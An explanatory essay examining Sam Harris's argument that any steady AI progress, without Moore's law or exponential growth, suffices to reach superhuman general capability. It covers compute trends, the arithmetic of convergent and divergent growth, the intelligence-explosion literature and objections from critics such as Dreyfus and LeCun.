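# Whether AI progress needs Moore's law or exponential growth to reach superhuman general capability

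## What the question asks

In a June 2016 TEDSummit talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris argued that people will sooner or later build machines more intelligent than themselves. "We don't need Moore's law to continue," he said. "We don't need exponential progress." Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each period, such as a doubling every year. Harris's reasoning, the steady-progress argument, is that continued improvement at any rate is enough to reach and then pass human-level general intelligence, given some premises about what intelligence is and how far it extends above the human level.

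It is hard to tell from the history of AI whether progress needs exponential growth, because nearly all recent progress came while the inputs to AI grew exponentially. The main input is compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that developers use to train AI systems, run them and experiment on them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares OpenAI's research compute with the time horizon of AI models, a measure from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's compute grew at nearly the same rate. Because the two rose together, nobody can tell from these trends alone how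 capability would have changed if compute had stood still. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker think it is unclear whether compute can keep growing that fast through 2030.

### Four kinds of growth

Harris mentioned Moore's law and exponential progress together, and people often treat them as the same thing. People use "exponential growth" to describe at least four different quantities in AI.

Moore's law, strictly defined, concerns only the number of transistors on a chip. Buyers of computing care more about price-performance, which is how much computing speed a dollar of hardware buys. Denser chips and better chip designs raise it, while higher seller margins lower it. *Chip performance per dollar*, by Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, puts the average gain at about 49% a year since 2023. Frontier training compute, the number of operations used to train the largest models of the day, has grown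 much faster, increasing fivefold a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Better chips account for only part of this growth, because developers also run more chips in parallel and train for longer.

The remaining quantity is capability, as measured by tests. Whether it grows exponentially depends on the unit, so a claim that AI progress is exponential, or no longer is, means little unless it names one. The time horizon has grown exponentially. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, has grown linearly at the frontier, by 14 points a year since September 2024. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) illustrates the problem with such units. It says that improving an image classifier from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than improving one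 from 89% to 94%, though both gain five points. The first improvement reduces errors by a factor of 500, and the second by a factor of less than two.

The table below uses invented cases to show how these quantities can grow at different rates. Each figure is the number of doublings over the same few years, so 0 means no growth, 2 means fourfold growth and 4 means sixteenfold growth. In these cases, time horizon doubles once for every two doublings of training compute, or of the efficiency with which developers use it, except in the bottom row, where more compute has stopped helping.

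| Invented case | Transistors per chip | Price-performance | Training compute | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips gain transistors, but prices rise as fast as speed; budgets stay flat | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transistor counts stall, but better designs give more speed per dollar | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Chips stall, but developers spend sixteen times as much | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Chips and budgets stall, but methods become sixteen times as efficient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
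| Developers spend sixteen times as much, but capability has hit a ceiling | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Conditions between early 2023 and mid-2024 were close to the case of stalled chips and rising budgets. Price-performance improved by only about 6% a year, on Epoch AI's figures, while quarterly spending on AI chips rose from under $4 billion to about $27 billion in constant 2025 dollars. Progress through better methods also has a partial precedent. According to a newsletter that appears in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model. In February 2026 Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. This evidence is weaker than it may look because the industry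 as a whole was still buying far more computing power every quarter, which developers could use for experiments and for running models.

### Inputs and outputs

Transistors, price-performance and compute are inputs to AI progress, and capability is the output. Harris's argument requires that capability keep improving, whatever inputs that takes. The distinction matters because an output can grow at a smooth exponential rate while the effort behind it rises steeply. Moore's law is itself an example. Hernandez and Brown quote a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping chip density doubling every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

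Linear growth adds a constant amount in each period. A quantity that starts at 1 and gains 9 a year runs 1, 10, 19, 28, whereas one that grows tenfold a year runs 1, 10, 100, 1,000. Researchers usually plot growth of the tenfold kind on a logarithmic chart, where equal distances up the axis stand for equal ratios, so that the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. The algebra is short. If a quantity y starts at y₀ and grows by a factor g each year, then after t years

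y = y₀ × gᵗ, and so log y = log y₀ + t × log g.

The right-hand equation describes a straight line with slope log g, so a straight line on a logarithmic chart means a constant growth factor, and a shallower line means a smaller factor. Linear growth appears on such a chart as a curve that flattens. Growth can slow and still be exponential. Compute that grows by 20% a year, after years of growing fivefold, is still growing exponentially.

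How much exponential growth in inputs matters depends on how those inputs translate into capabilities. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind, describe two possibilities. New capabilities might grow in proportion to inputs, in which case exponential inputs give exponential progress. Or returns might diminish so sharply that even linear progress requires exponential inputs. They expect the actual relationship to be one of these or something in between.

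Suppose that returns diminish in this way, that each step up in capability takes ten times the compute of the step before, and that superhuman machines are three steps above the present ones. Superhuman machines would then need 1,000 times today's compute. A developer whose compute grows tenfold a year gets there in three years. A developer who starts from the same point and adds nine times the starting amount every year has as much compute after one year, but needs 111 years to reach the goal. Harris's argument holds for both developers, since both eventually reach the goal, but the difference matters to anyone planning for the next decade because only the first gets there in that time.

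Compute is only part of the input. Researchers also keep finding methods and data that let a model reach a given level of performance with less compute, which is called a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by this gain since a base year. A developer with 100 times the compute and methods 10 times as efficient has 1,000 times the effective compute, meaning that the old methods would have needed 1,000 times the original compute to do as well. Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute for the largest AI experiments rose 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018, the product of a 300,000-fold increase in compute and a 25-fold gain in efficiency.

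In the example above, the slow developer needed 111 years to reach 1,000 times its original compute. If its efficiency also grows linearly, adding twice the starting value each year, the two gains multiply, and effective compute reaches 1,000 times its original level in a little over seven years without any exponential growth.

Losing Moore's law would not necessarily end exponential growth. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors, 1.5 for compute per dollar, 2.5 for investment in hardware and 3 for algorithmic efficiency, and round the result of 11.25 down to 10. If hardware stopped improving, the other two factors would still give growth of 7.5 times a year. If investment also stopped growing, efficiency alone would still give exponential growth of 3 times a year. These calculations treat the factors as independent, which they may not be. Better methods come from experiments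 that use compute, and Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress. Under that assumption, efficiency gains would slow if growth in compute slowed.

Effective compute is also less well defined than a count of operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes it as a relative metric, because an analyst has to pick a level of performance at which to compare old and new methods. Epoch AI points out that a method may save more compute in a large training run than in a small one. If so, no single multiplier is right for every scale.

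### Superhuman general capability

Superhuman general capability is performance above that of the best people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superhuman performance in a single domain does not qualify. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

Other definitions set the bar lower or higher. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the cognitive abilities of a well-educated individual, and distinguishes this from the combined knowledge and skills of all such people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a stricter standard from the forecasting literature, under which a system must match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues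 distinguish general systems from narrow ones and reserve the top level of their scale, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), for systems that outperform 100% of humans. Genewein and colleagues set a still higher bar for superintelligence, which would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. Superhuman general capability, as defined here, is close to the top of Morris's scale for general systems and well below Genewein's standard. Forecasters who agree about the pace of progress can therefore differ by years on when "superintelligence" will arrive.

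In late 2026, AI systems outperform people in some domains but not in others. Genewein and colleagues consider current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough even for AGI, which they place at roughly the median person's level. They list several feats of AI systems, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

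### Whether and how soon

The question has two parts: whether AI would ever reach superhuman general capability without exponential growth, and how long that would take. Harris addressed the first. He called it a "total non sequitur" to reassure people by saying that such machines are 50 or 100 years away, and on his own terms he had a point, since the machines would still arrive. But his argument gives no way to tell whether the wait would be three years or 111, which is most of what people want to know when they ask about Moore's law.

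The questions overlap. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, but they allow that diminishing returns or hard limits on effective compute might determine what level machines can reach. Such a limit would affect how capable AI ever becomes, as well as when it reaches a given level.

Philosophical arguments mainly address whether continued improvement would lead to superhuman general capability or could go on indefinitely and still fall short. Trend extrapolation forecasts how soon AI might reach that capability by extending a measured past trend, and it assumes that the causes of the trend persist. Scaling experiments test how outputs depend on inputs. Researchers train models with different amounts of compute and fit a scaling law, a formula that links a model's error to its size, training data and compute. Records of chips, spending and power indicate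 which inputs have grown and what might stop that growth, and measurements of algorithmic efficiency indicate how much progress came from something other than more compute. Researchers have also used mathematical models and expert estimates to assess how a slowdown in compute growth would affect progress. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

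That model leaves out the possibility that AI systems take over much of the work of improving AI. Observations of AI systems speeding up AI research are the most recent kind of evidence, and they could change the answer to both questions. Better systems would do better research, which would produce better systems, and this research feedback loop might sustain rapid progress after chips and budgets had stopped growing. In principle it could make growth faster than exponential, with a growth rate that keeps rising. But research might hit a compute bottleneck, where the compute available for experiments limits the speed of research however much research labour there is.

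## The argument that any steady progress is enough

Harris rested his case on three assumptions, and told anyone who doubts that superintelligent machines are possible to find a fault in one of them. As numbered premises, they run:

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
2. People will continue to improve their intelligent machines.
3. Humans probably do not stand at the peak of possible intelligence, or anywhere near it.

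The conclusion is that people will eventually build machines more intelligent than themselves, unless something interrupts them.

If intelligence is information processing, then a machine can in principle have it. Harris pointed to the brain, which is made of atoms and thinks flexibly across many domains. Matter can therefore produce general intelligence, and he saw no reason the matter had to be living.

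He argued that improvement will continue because people want to cure cancer, understand economies and improve climate science, and intelligence helps with all of these. He imagined two doors. Behind one, hardware and software permanently stop getting better, which he thought would take something on the scale of a nuclear war or an asteroid impact. Behind the other, machines improve year after year until they overtake people.

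The argument needs the premise about the peak because, if nothing could be more intelligent than a person, continued improvement would end in machines that equalled people but did not surpass them. Harris placed the mathematician John von Neumann, a common candidate for the smartest person who ever lived, on a spectrum of intelligence with ordinary people and a chicken, and argued that the spectrum very likely extends far beyond von Neumann.

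He added that machines could surpass people through speed alone. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so in his example a machine no smarter than a team of university researchers would do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week. The arithmetic is right, since a million weeks is a little over 19,000 years, but the conclusion holds only if the machine needs no more sequential steps per thought than a brain does.

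Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. It needs a further premise:

4. The improvements add up to at least the distance between present machines and human intelligence.

Improvements can continue forever and still add up to a limited total. The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1, however many terms it has. Harris assumed that AI progress would not level off below superhuman capability when he said that "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone".

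### Where the argument comes from

The reasoning is older than Moore's law, which dates from 1965. The British statistician I. J. Good thought that if people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more (Good, 1962). People could then educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Like Harris's spectrum, Good's sequence puts the genius only slightly above the ordinary person, so a method that reaches the ordinary person's level is unlikely to stop there.

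*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion", a phrase Harris borrowed in his talk. Good predicted that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines.

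Good also thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, a forecast that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted in *Technological Singularity*. The century ended without one. This counts against Good's sense of timing but does not refute his argument, which does not depend on a date. That is also a drawback, because no missed deadline could ever refute the argument.

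By the 2000s people were using the word "singularity" both for Good's idea and for forecasts based on Moore's law. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), separated three views:

- Accelerating change, which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is the view that technology feeds on itself and so speeds up. In its strong form, progress follows smooth and typically exponential curves, which forecasters can use to date the arrival of AI.
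- The event horizon, Vinge's view, is that people cannot foresee what happens once minds smarter than theirs exist.
- The intelligence explosion, Good's view, is that minds smarter than any human would use their intelligence to become smarter still.

Yudkowsky thought that the basic claims of the three views supported one another but that the strong versions tended to conflict. For instance, a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the world of 2099 assumes that progress will keep its old pace, but in an intelligence explosion, progress would run at the speed of transistors. Yudkowsky added that an explosion need not follow a smooth exponential path. Only the strong form of accelerating change depends on an exponential trend. Harris's argument is closest to the intelligence explosion, but adds that people will reach the starting point however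 slowly they progress.

The philosopher David Chalmers makes the most careful version of the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He defines AI as a system at the level of an average human, AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+, unless a "defeater" (a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention) intervenes.

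Chalmers did not rely on Moore's law either. He thought software was a bigger bottleneck than hardware, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He therefore considered hardware trends a poor guide to when AI would arrive. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half.

His main addition is the idea of an extendible method, a method of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation, the close simulation of a particular brain, has a similar limit, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning is probably extendible, since developers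 can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

Harris's argument that any steady progress is enough could fail if progress consisted of ever more faithful copies of people, because it could then stop at the human level. Harris allowed for this case in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (2015), his answer to that year's Edge annual question. He wrote that human-level intelligence is a "false goal" except for a machine that emulates a human brain with all its limitations. His laptop already had superhuman memory and powers of calculation, he argued, so a machine that also had general intelligence would exceed people at once.

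Harris's Edge answer contains an early form of the line about Moore's law. He wrote that people "need only continue to produce better computers", and that they will do so unless they destroy themselves or meet their end some other way. Taken literally, this refers only to hardware, whereas in his talk a year later he mentioned both hardware and software. The earlier version is weaker because faster computers would not by themselves supply the algorithms that Chalmers considered the main obstacle.

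Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, stated explicitly that they did not assume Moore's law. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its preferences across many domains, divided by the resources it uses. By this definition, a machine that doubles its performance by using twice the computing power is no more intelligent than before. But superhuman general capability is a matter of performance, so an improvement counts toward it whether it comes from better methods or more resources.

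### Human level and self-improvement

Two thresholds matter in these arguments: human-level intelligence, and the point at which machines can improve themselves or design their successors without human researchers. In Harris's argument, people build machines smarter than themselves, and the machines then begin to improve themselves. The machine Good defined surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so it must also surpass them at designing machines.

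It is not certain whether AI will match people at most tasks before it can improve itself. Chalmers points out that a system far below human intelligence overall could in principle start the process of self-improvement if it were good enough at designing better systems, though he knew of no clear case. For today's AI, this would mean handling the whole development cycle, which Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes as running from research questions and experiments to building and testing new systems. A machine might do all of that and still be worse than people at other tasks, such as judging a legal dispute. It might also match people at most tasks but lack the research judgement to improve itself.

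How much progress people have to make themselves depends on where self-improvement begins. Suppose present machines are 100 points short of human level on some scale and self-improvement begins 40 points from here. People then have to supply only those 40 points, and the machines might supply the other 60. If self-improvement begins 150 points from here, people have to supply all 100 points, and the steady-progress argument has to rest on human effort alone until machines reach human level.

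Harris's argument for human-level machines does not depend on self-improvement, since people could in principle make every improvement themselves. Self-improvement matters more for how quickly and how far machines would move beyond that level. The strength of this effect depends on how much each generation of machines can improve on the one before.

### How improvements add up

Whether progress reaches a threshold is a question about a sum. Let G be the gap between present machines and the threshold on some scale of capability, and let r(t) be the rate of progress at time t. The progress that accumulates by time T is

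P(T) = ∫₀ᵀ r(t) dt,

and machines reach the threshold at the first T for which P(T) ≥ G.

If the rate is a constant r, the gap G closes at T = G/r. Any constant rate above zero is therefore enough, as Harris claimed. A gap of 100 points closes in 10 years at 10 points a year, and in 10,000 years at 0.01 points a year.

The rate of progress can vary, as long as its average over long periods stays above some fixed positive number m, however small. The wait is then at most about G/m, plus some extra time in case progress is slow at first. If AI made no progress for twenty years and then resumed at the old pace, superhuman general capability would arrive twenty years later than it otherwise would have.

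But a rate that is always positive is not enough. Suppose that the first year brings a gain of a and that each later year brings half the gain of the year before. The total is

a + a/2 + a/4 + a/8 + … = 2a.

If machines gain an amount a in the first year and half as much in each year as in the year before, they improve forever, but their total gain never reaches 2a. They would close a gap of 1.5a in two years but would never close a gap of 2a. More generally, if each year's gain is a fraction q of the one before, the total approaches a/(1 − q). When q is 0.9, the limit is ten times the first year's gain.

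Harris considers two outcomes: either something like a war or an asteroid stops improvement, or improvement continues until machines overtake people. The halving example fits neither, because improvement continues but machines never overtake people.

Some shrinking rates do reach every threshold, but extremely slowly. Suppose that the rate at time t is c/t, so that progress in year 100 is a tenth as fast as in year 10. Counting from year 1, accumulated progress is

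∫₁ᵀ (c/t) dt = c ln T,

where ln is the natural logarithm. This grows without limit, so machines eventually close any gap. For a gap of 10c they need T = e¹⁰, which is about 22,000 years. For a gap of 20c they need about 485 million years. If the rate shrinks only a little faster, as c/t², the total can never exceed c.

The same arithmetic applies to machines that improve themselves. Chalmers discusses a case of diminishing returns in which a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Multiplying these increases together (1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 and so on) gives a total gain that approaches about 21%, so a machine that began slightly above human level would never improve by more than that, however many generations followed.

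Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but he thought increasing returns were at least plausible. He argued that small differences in ability between people, such as that between Alan Turing and an average human, can lead to large differences in what they design. If each 10% gain let the next generation gain at least another 10%, intelligence would double in about seven generations and grow a hundredfold in fewer than fifty.

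Yudkowsky stated a similar condition by comparing self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is below one, the reaction eventually dies out. At an average of 0.5, an initial improvement leads to a total of two, including itself. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at 0.99 it is a hundred. So even a feedback loop too weak to explode could carry machines across a moderate gap.

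Chalmers also discusses a "speed explosion", in which the total time approaches a limit instead of capability. Suppose that AI researchers run on computers whose speed they double every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics rule this out, but the example shows how growth can be faster than exponential. In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, while here each takes half as long as the one before.

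### An illustrative gap of 10,000 times

Suppose, for illustration, that superhuman general capability needs 10,000 times today's effective compute. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, reaching that level takes ln 10,000 / ln g years. If it instead grows each year by an amount equal to today's level, it will be 1 + t times today's level after t years, so reaching 10,000 times takes 9,999 years.

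The table below also includes cases where effective compute is the product of several inputs that each grow linearly, such as computing speed per dollar, spending on hardware and algorithmic efficiency. If each of these three grows every year by its present-day amount, effective compute after t years is (1 + t)³ times today's.

| Invented growth of effective compute | Years to 10,000 times today's level |
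|---|---|
| Fivefold every year | 5.7 |
| Threefold every year | 8.4 |
| Three inputs grow linearly and multiply | 20.5 |
| Doubling every two years | 27 |
| Two inputs grow linearly and multiply | 99 |
| 1% a year | 926 |
| One present-day amount added each year | 9,999 |
| Fivefold in the first year, with the logarithm of the yearly factor halving after that | Never; the limit is 25 times |

Exponential growth can be slow. If effective compute grows by 1% a year, it takes more than nine centuries to reach the target. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy makes this point with a savings account that pays 1% interest. The balance grows exponentially, but the owner does not experience a "wealth explosion".

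Growth can also be fairly fast without being exponential. In the case with three linear inputs, effective compute reaches the target sooner than it would by doubling every two years. Much of this advantage comes from the early years, because each input doubles in the first year, which multiplies effective compute by eight. If each input added only half its present-day amount every year, reaching the target would take about 41 years, which is longer than at the pace of Moore's law but still within a working life. This estimate also assumes that the inputs grow independently.

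The estimate of how much compute is needed matters much less under fast exponential growth. If the requirement were a million times today's effective compute instead of ten thousand, the wait would lengthen from 5.7 years to 8.6 at fivefold annual growth, from 27 years to 40 at a doubling every two years, and from about 10,000 years to a million if one present-day amount were added each year. Nobody knows how large the gap is, but a forecaster who expects fast exponential growth can be wrong about it by a factor of a hundred and miss the date by only a few years.

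Slow progress also makes arrival less certain. Harris's conclusion holds only if nothing interrupts progress first, and a longer wait leaves more time for an interruption. Suppose that each year brings a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that ends progress for good. The chance of reaching the 10,000-fold target would be about 99% with fivefold growth a year, 97% with a doubling every two years, and 40% with 1% growth a year. If each year instead added an amount equal to today's level, the chance would be about one in 22,000. Unless the risk of a permanent interruption is zero or falls quickly enough over time, the rate of progress affects whether machines ever reach the threshold, and Harris was wrong to say that it doesn't matter.

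### What has to be steady

The quantity that has to keep improving is capability, and the growth in inputs that this takes depends on how far returns diminish. If capability rose in direct proportion to effective compute, adding the same amount of compute every year would be enough. Suppose instead that capability rises by a fixed amount each time effective compute multiplies by a fixed factor, so that

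capability gained = c × ln(effective compute ÷ today's effective compute).

A developer that multiplies its effective compute fivefold every year then makes constant progress and closes a gap of 10c in about six years. A developer that each year adds an amount equal to its present-day effective compute makes progress at a rate of c/(1 + t), almost the same as in the c/t case above. It also closes the gap, but takes about 22,000 years. With returns like these, capability doesn't need to grow exponentially, as Harris said, but steady progress in capability requires exponential growth in inputs.

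Chalmers's argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. He concedes that if it succeeds on one measure, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. For example, scores of 100, 110 and 121 rise by 10% each time, but their logarithms rise by equal amounts, so the percentage gain in the logarithms shrinks at every step. The claim that each generation improves in proportion to the last is therefore true only on the original scale. Chalmers responds by using only measures that agree reasonably well with people's intuitive sense of how intelligent something is.

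Harris's argument is less exposed to this problem. Changing the scale moves the threshold along with the machines, so it can change whether their progress looks steady but not whether they cross the threshold. If a machine solves 50% of the problems on a test, then 75%, then 87.5%, its gains halve each time. Its error rate also halves each time, which is steady progress on a logarithmic scale of errors. If human experts solve 99% of the problems, the machine overtakes them at the seventh score in the series. If human experts make no errors, it never overtakes them, because their level is infinitely far away on the logarithmic scale. Steady progress on a scale guarantees success only if the threshold is a finite distance away on that scale.

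The scale also has to cover the right abilities, because an average over many tasks can keep rising while performance on some of them hardly improves. If a machine gains 10 points a year on nine tasks and nothing on a tenth, its average rises by a steady 9 points a year, but it never reaches the human level on the tenth. Chalmers raised a related doubt about self-improvement: a machine that keeps improving its own programming ability need not become better at solving scientific or social problems. He suspected that enough abilities would improve together for an explosion in one to matter, but he called how closely abilities are correlated an open question.

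## Objections that progress may stop or lead elsewhere

Some objections to the steady-progress argument have little to do with how fast AI improves. Machines might be improving along a path that never leads to general intelligence. Intelligence might not be one quantity that a machine can have more of, or it might have a ceiling. People might also stop building better machines. Exponential growth would weaken only this last objection, because faster progress leaves people less time to stop.

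### Progress on the wrong path

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI research, thought it a mistake to assume that research moves along a continuum with general intelligence at its end, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress" (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). He called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

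A method in AI might improve steadily for years and still have a limit short of general intelligence, just as the monkey gets closer to the moon only until it reaches the top of the tree. Climbing the tree also does not teach anyone to build a rocket. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Mitchell also quotes, thought that Moore's law had hidden such a limit, because chips kept getting better and researchers believed they were making progress when perhaps they were not. If Brooks is right, exponential growth in hardware can keep a field on the wrong path for longer.

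Mitchell lists several systems that people hailed as first steps, including the chess computer Deep Blue and the language model GPT-3. Today's language models draw little on Deep Blue, so as a step towards general AI it looks much like the monkey's climb. GPT-3 led further, because developers extended its methods to build later chatbots. It is hard to tell in advance which systems will lead further.

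Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, told an audience in Paris in September 2026 that large language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026). These models learn mainly to predict the next word. LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to start a company called AMI Labs, wants machines to build a world model, an internal representation of their surroundings that lets them predict the results of their actions.

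One of his arguments is that training on text alone cannot produce human-level intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports his estimate that the internet's public text amounts to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly the visual information that a child receives in four years. The comparison is rough, because much of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before, so a byte of video usually carries less new information than a byte of text. The argument also applies only to models trained on text alone, and developers now train many models on images and sound as well.

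LeCun has since offered some experimental support. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve…*, describes a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted in October. They claim that a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If other researchers confirm this, a change of method could replace a lot of computing power, at least for that kind of learning. Such confirmation would not show that the small model can match the large one in other areas, such as programming.

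LeCun does not reject Harris's conclusion. Alliancy reports that he expects an intelligence superior to people's to emerge eventually, though not within three years. In June 2026 he also put his view of language models more mildly, saying that improving them could be one path but "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). Harris's argument still works for language models if they are only slow. If they are a dead end, developers need another method, and improving language models faster would not be enough to find it.

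The usual answer to the first-step fallacy is that Harris's argument concerns the whole field, and researchers can abandon a method that has stopped improving. However, LeCun thinks no large AI company dares to leave the dominant approach for fear of falling behind. If he is right, a change of method will probably be delayed, but this is no reason to think it will never happen. Investors put $1.03 billion into AMI Labs in March 2026 to try a different approach.

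### What the brain proves

Changing methods helps only if some method works. Harris's example of the human brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible, because people already have it.

The human brain proves only that human-level intelligence is possible. It does not show which method will produce general intelligence in a machine, or how long researchers will take to find it. Evolution took an enormous amount of time. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Mitchell quotes, wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode a billion years of experience. Engineers can plan, copy and measure, so that figure does not predict how long they will need, but it shows that something possible can still take very long to find. The claim that machines can exceed human-level intelligence needs separate support.

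Mitchell also questions whether intelligence is all in the brain. She cites research on embodied cognition, according to which people's concepts depend on perception, movement and emotion, and she thinks it unclear whether intelligence can be separated from these. If intelligence does need a body, that would not make superhuman general capability impossible, because a body is a physical system too. But developers may have to build robots and let them learn in the physical world. This would probably slow developers down, since a robot can practise walking at the speed of a computer simulation only if the simulation is very good.

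Tests of generality give some evidence about whether today's methods are near their limit. The ARC Prize Foundation designs puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments where it must work out the rules. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%, according to the revised version of its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, according to the foundation's report *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

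OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then received two scores on the same day in September, which the foundation published in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, the software the foundation uses to connect any company's model to the test, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. The lower score is the fair one for comparing companies. The higher score suggests that much of the model's difficulty with the Standard harness was in keeping track of a long game rather than in working out new rules.

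A rise from 0.5% to at least 62.7% in six months is hard to reconcile with the view that current methods cannot handle anything unfamiliar, but it does not show how much further those methods can improve. Mitchell warned in 2021 that researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to test, and that a machine can often score well through shortcuts without having the skill. The foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI. Each time machines pass a test, critics can also point to something else machines cannot do. That is fair as long as such things exist, but it makes the objection hard to refute before AI reaches the goal.

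### Intelligence as several abilities

Harris placed a chicken, ordinary people and John von Neumann on one spectrum. In Conscious Entities' *It's not Intelligence*, a reply to his talk, the blogger Peter Hankins objects that the word "intelligence" covers at least three different things:

- Computation is the capacity to manipulate numbers according to rules.
- Inventiveness is whatever allows people to keep designing better machines.
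- Agency is the capacity to have desires, plans and intentions.

Hankins agrees that computers keep getting faster, but he doubts that this makes them better at thinking. Walsh (2016) similarly argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that a dog would be unlikely to play chess however fast it thought. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) replies that a machine might also have more powerful mental representations, which would improve the quality of its thinking.

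Hankins argues that inventiveness depends heavily on circumstances. Hero of Alexandria could design a steam engine in antiquity, but he lacked the metallurgy to make strong boilers. People may therefore already be inventive enough for something like the maximum rate of progress. Hankins also thinks that a thing either has agency or does not, so no machine could have more of it than a person.

Hankins also saw few signs of original thought in AI, a judgement that now looks wrong given the mathematical proofs AI systems have since produced. But his main point does not depend on it. If these abilities are separate, "more intelligent than a person" may have no clear meaning for a machine that has more of one ability and less of another than a person has.

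The steady-progress argument can manage without a single scale if it is restated task by task. Let hᵢ be the performance of the best people on task i, and mᵢ(t) the performance of machines at time t. The claim is then that, for nearly every task i that people do, there is a time Tᵢ after which

mᵢ(t) > hᵢ.

Every comparison is between a machine and a person at the same task, so nobody has to compare chess with driving or decide how much intelligence each requires. Agency in Hankins's sense matters only if it affects performance. If a task leaves no room to do better than a competent person, as with simple arithmetic, a machine only has to match people at it.

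Restated this way, the argument still holds, but it requires progress to close the gap on nearly every task separately, and the slowest of those tasks determines the date. Suppose that machines overtake the best people at 90 tasks out of 100 within ten years and at another eight within forty, but never at the last two. They then reach superhuman general capability within forty years if "nearly all" means 95 tasks, but never if it means 99.

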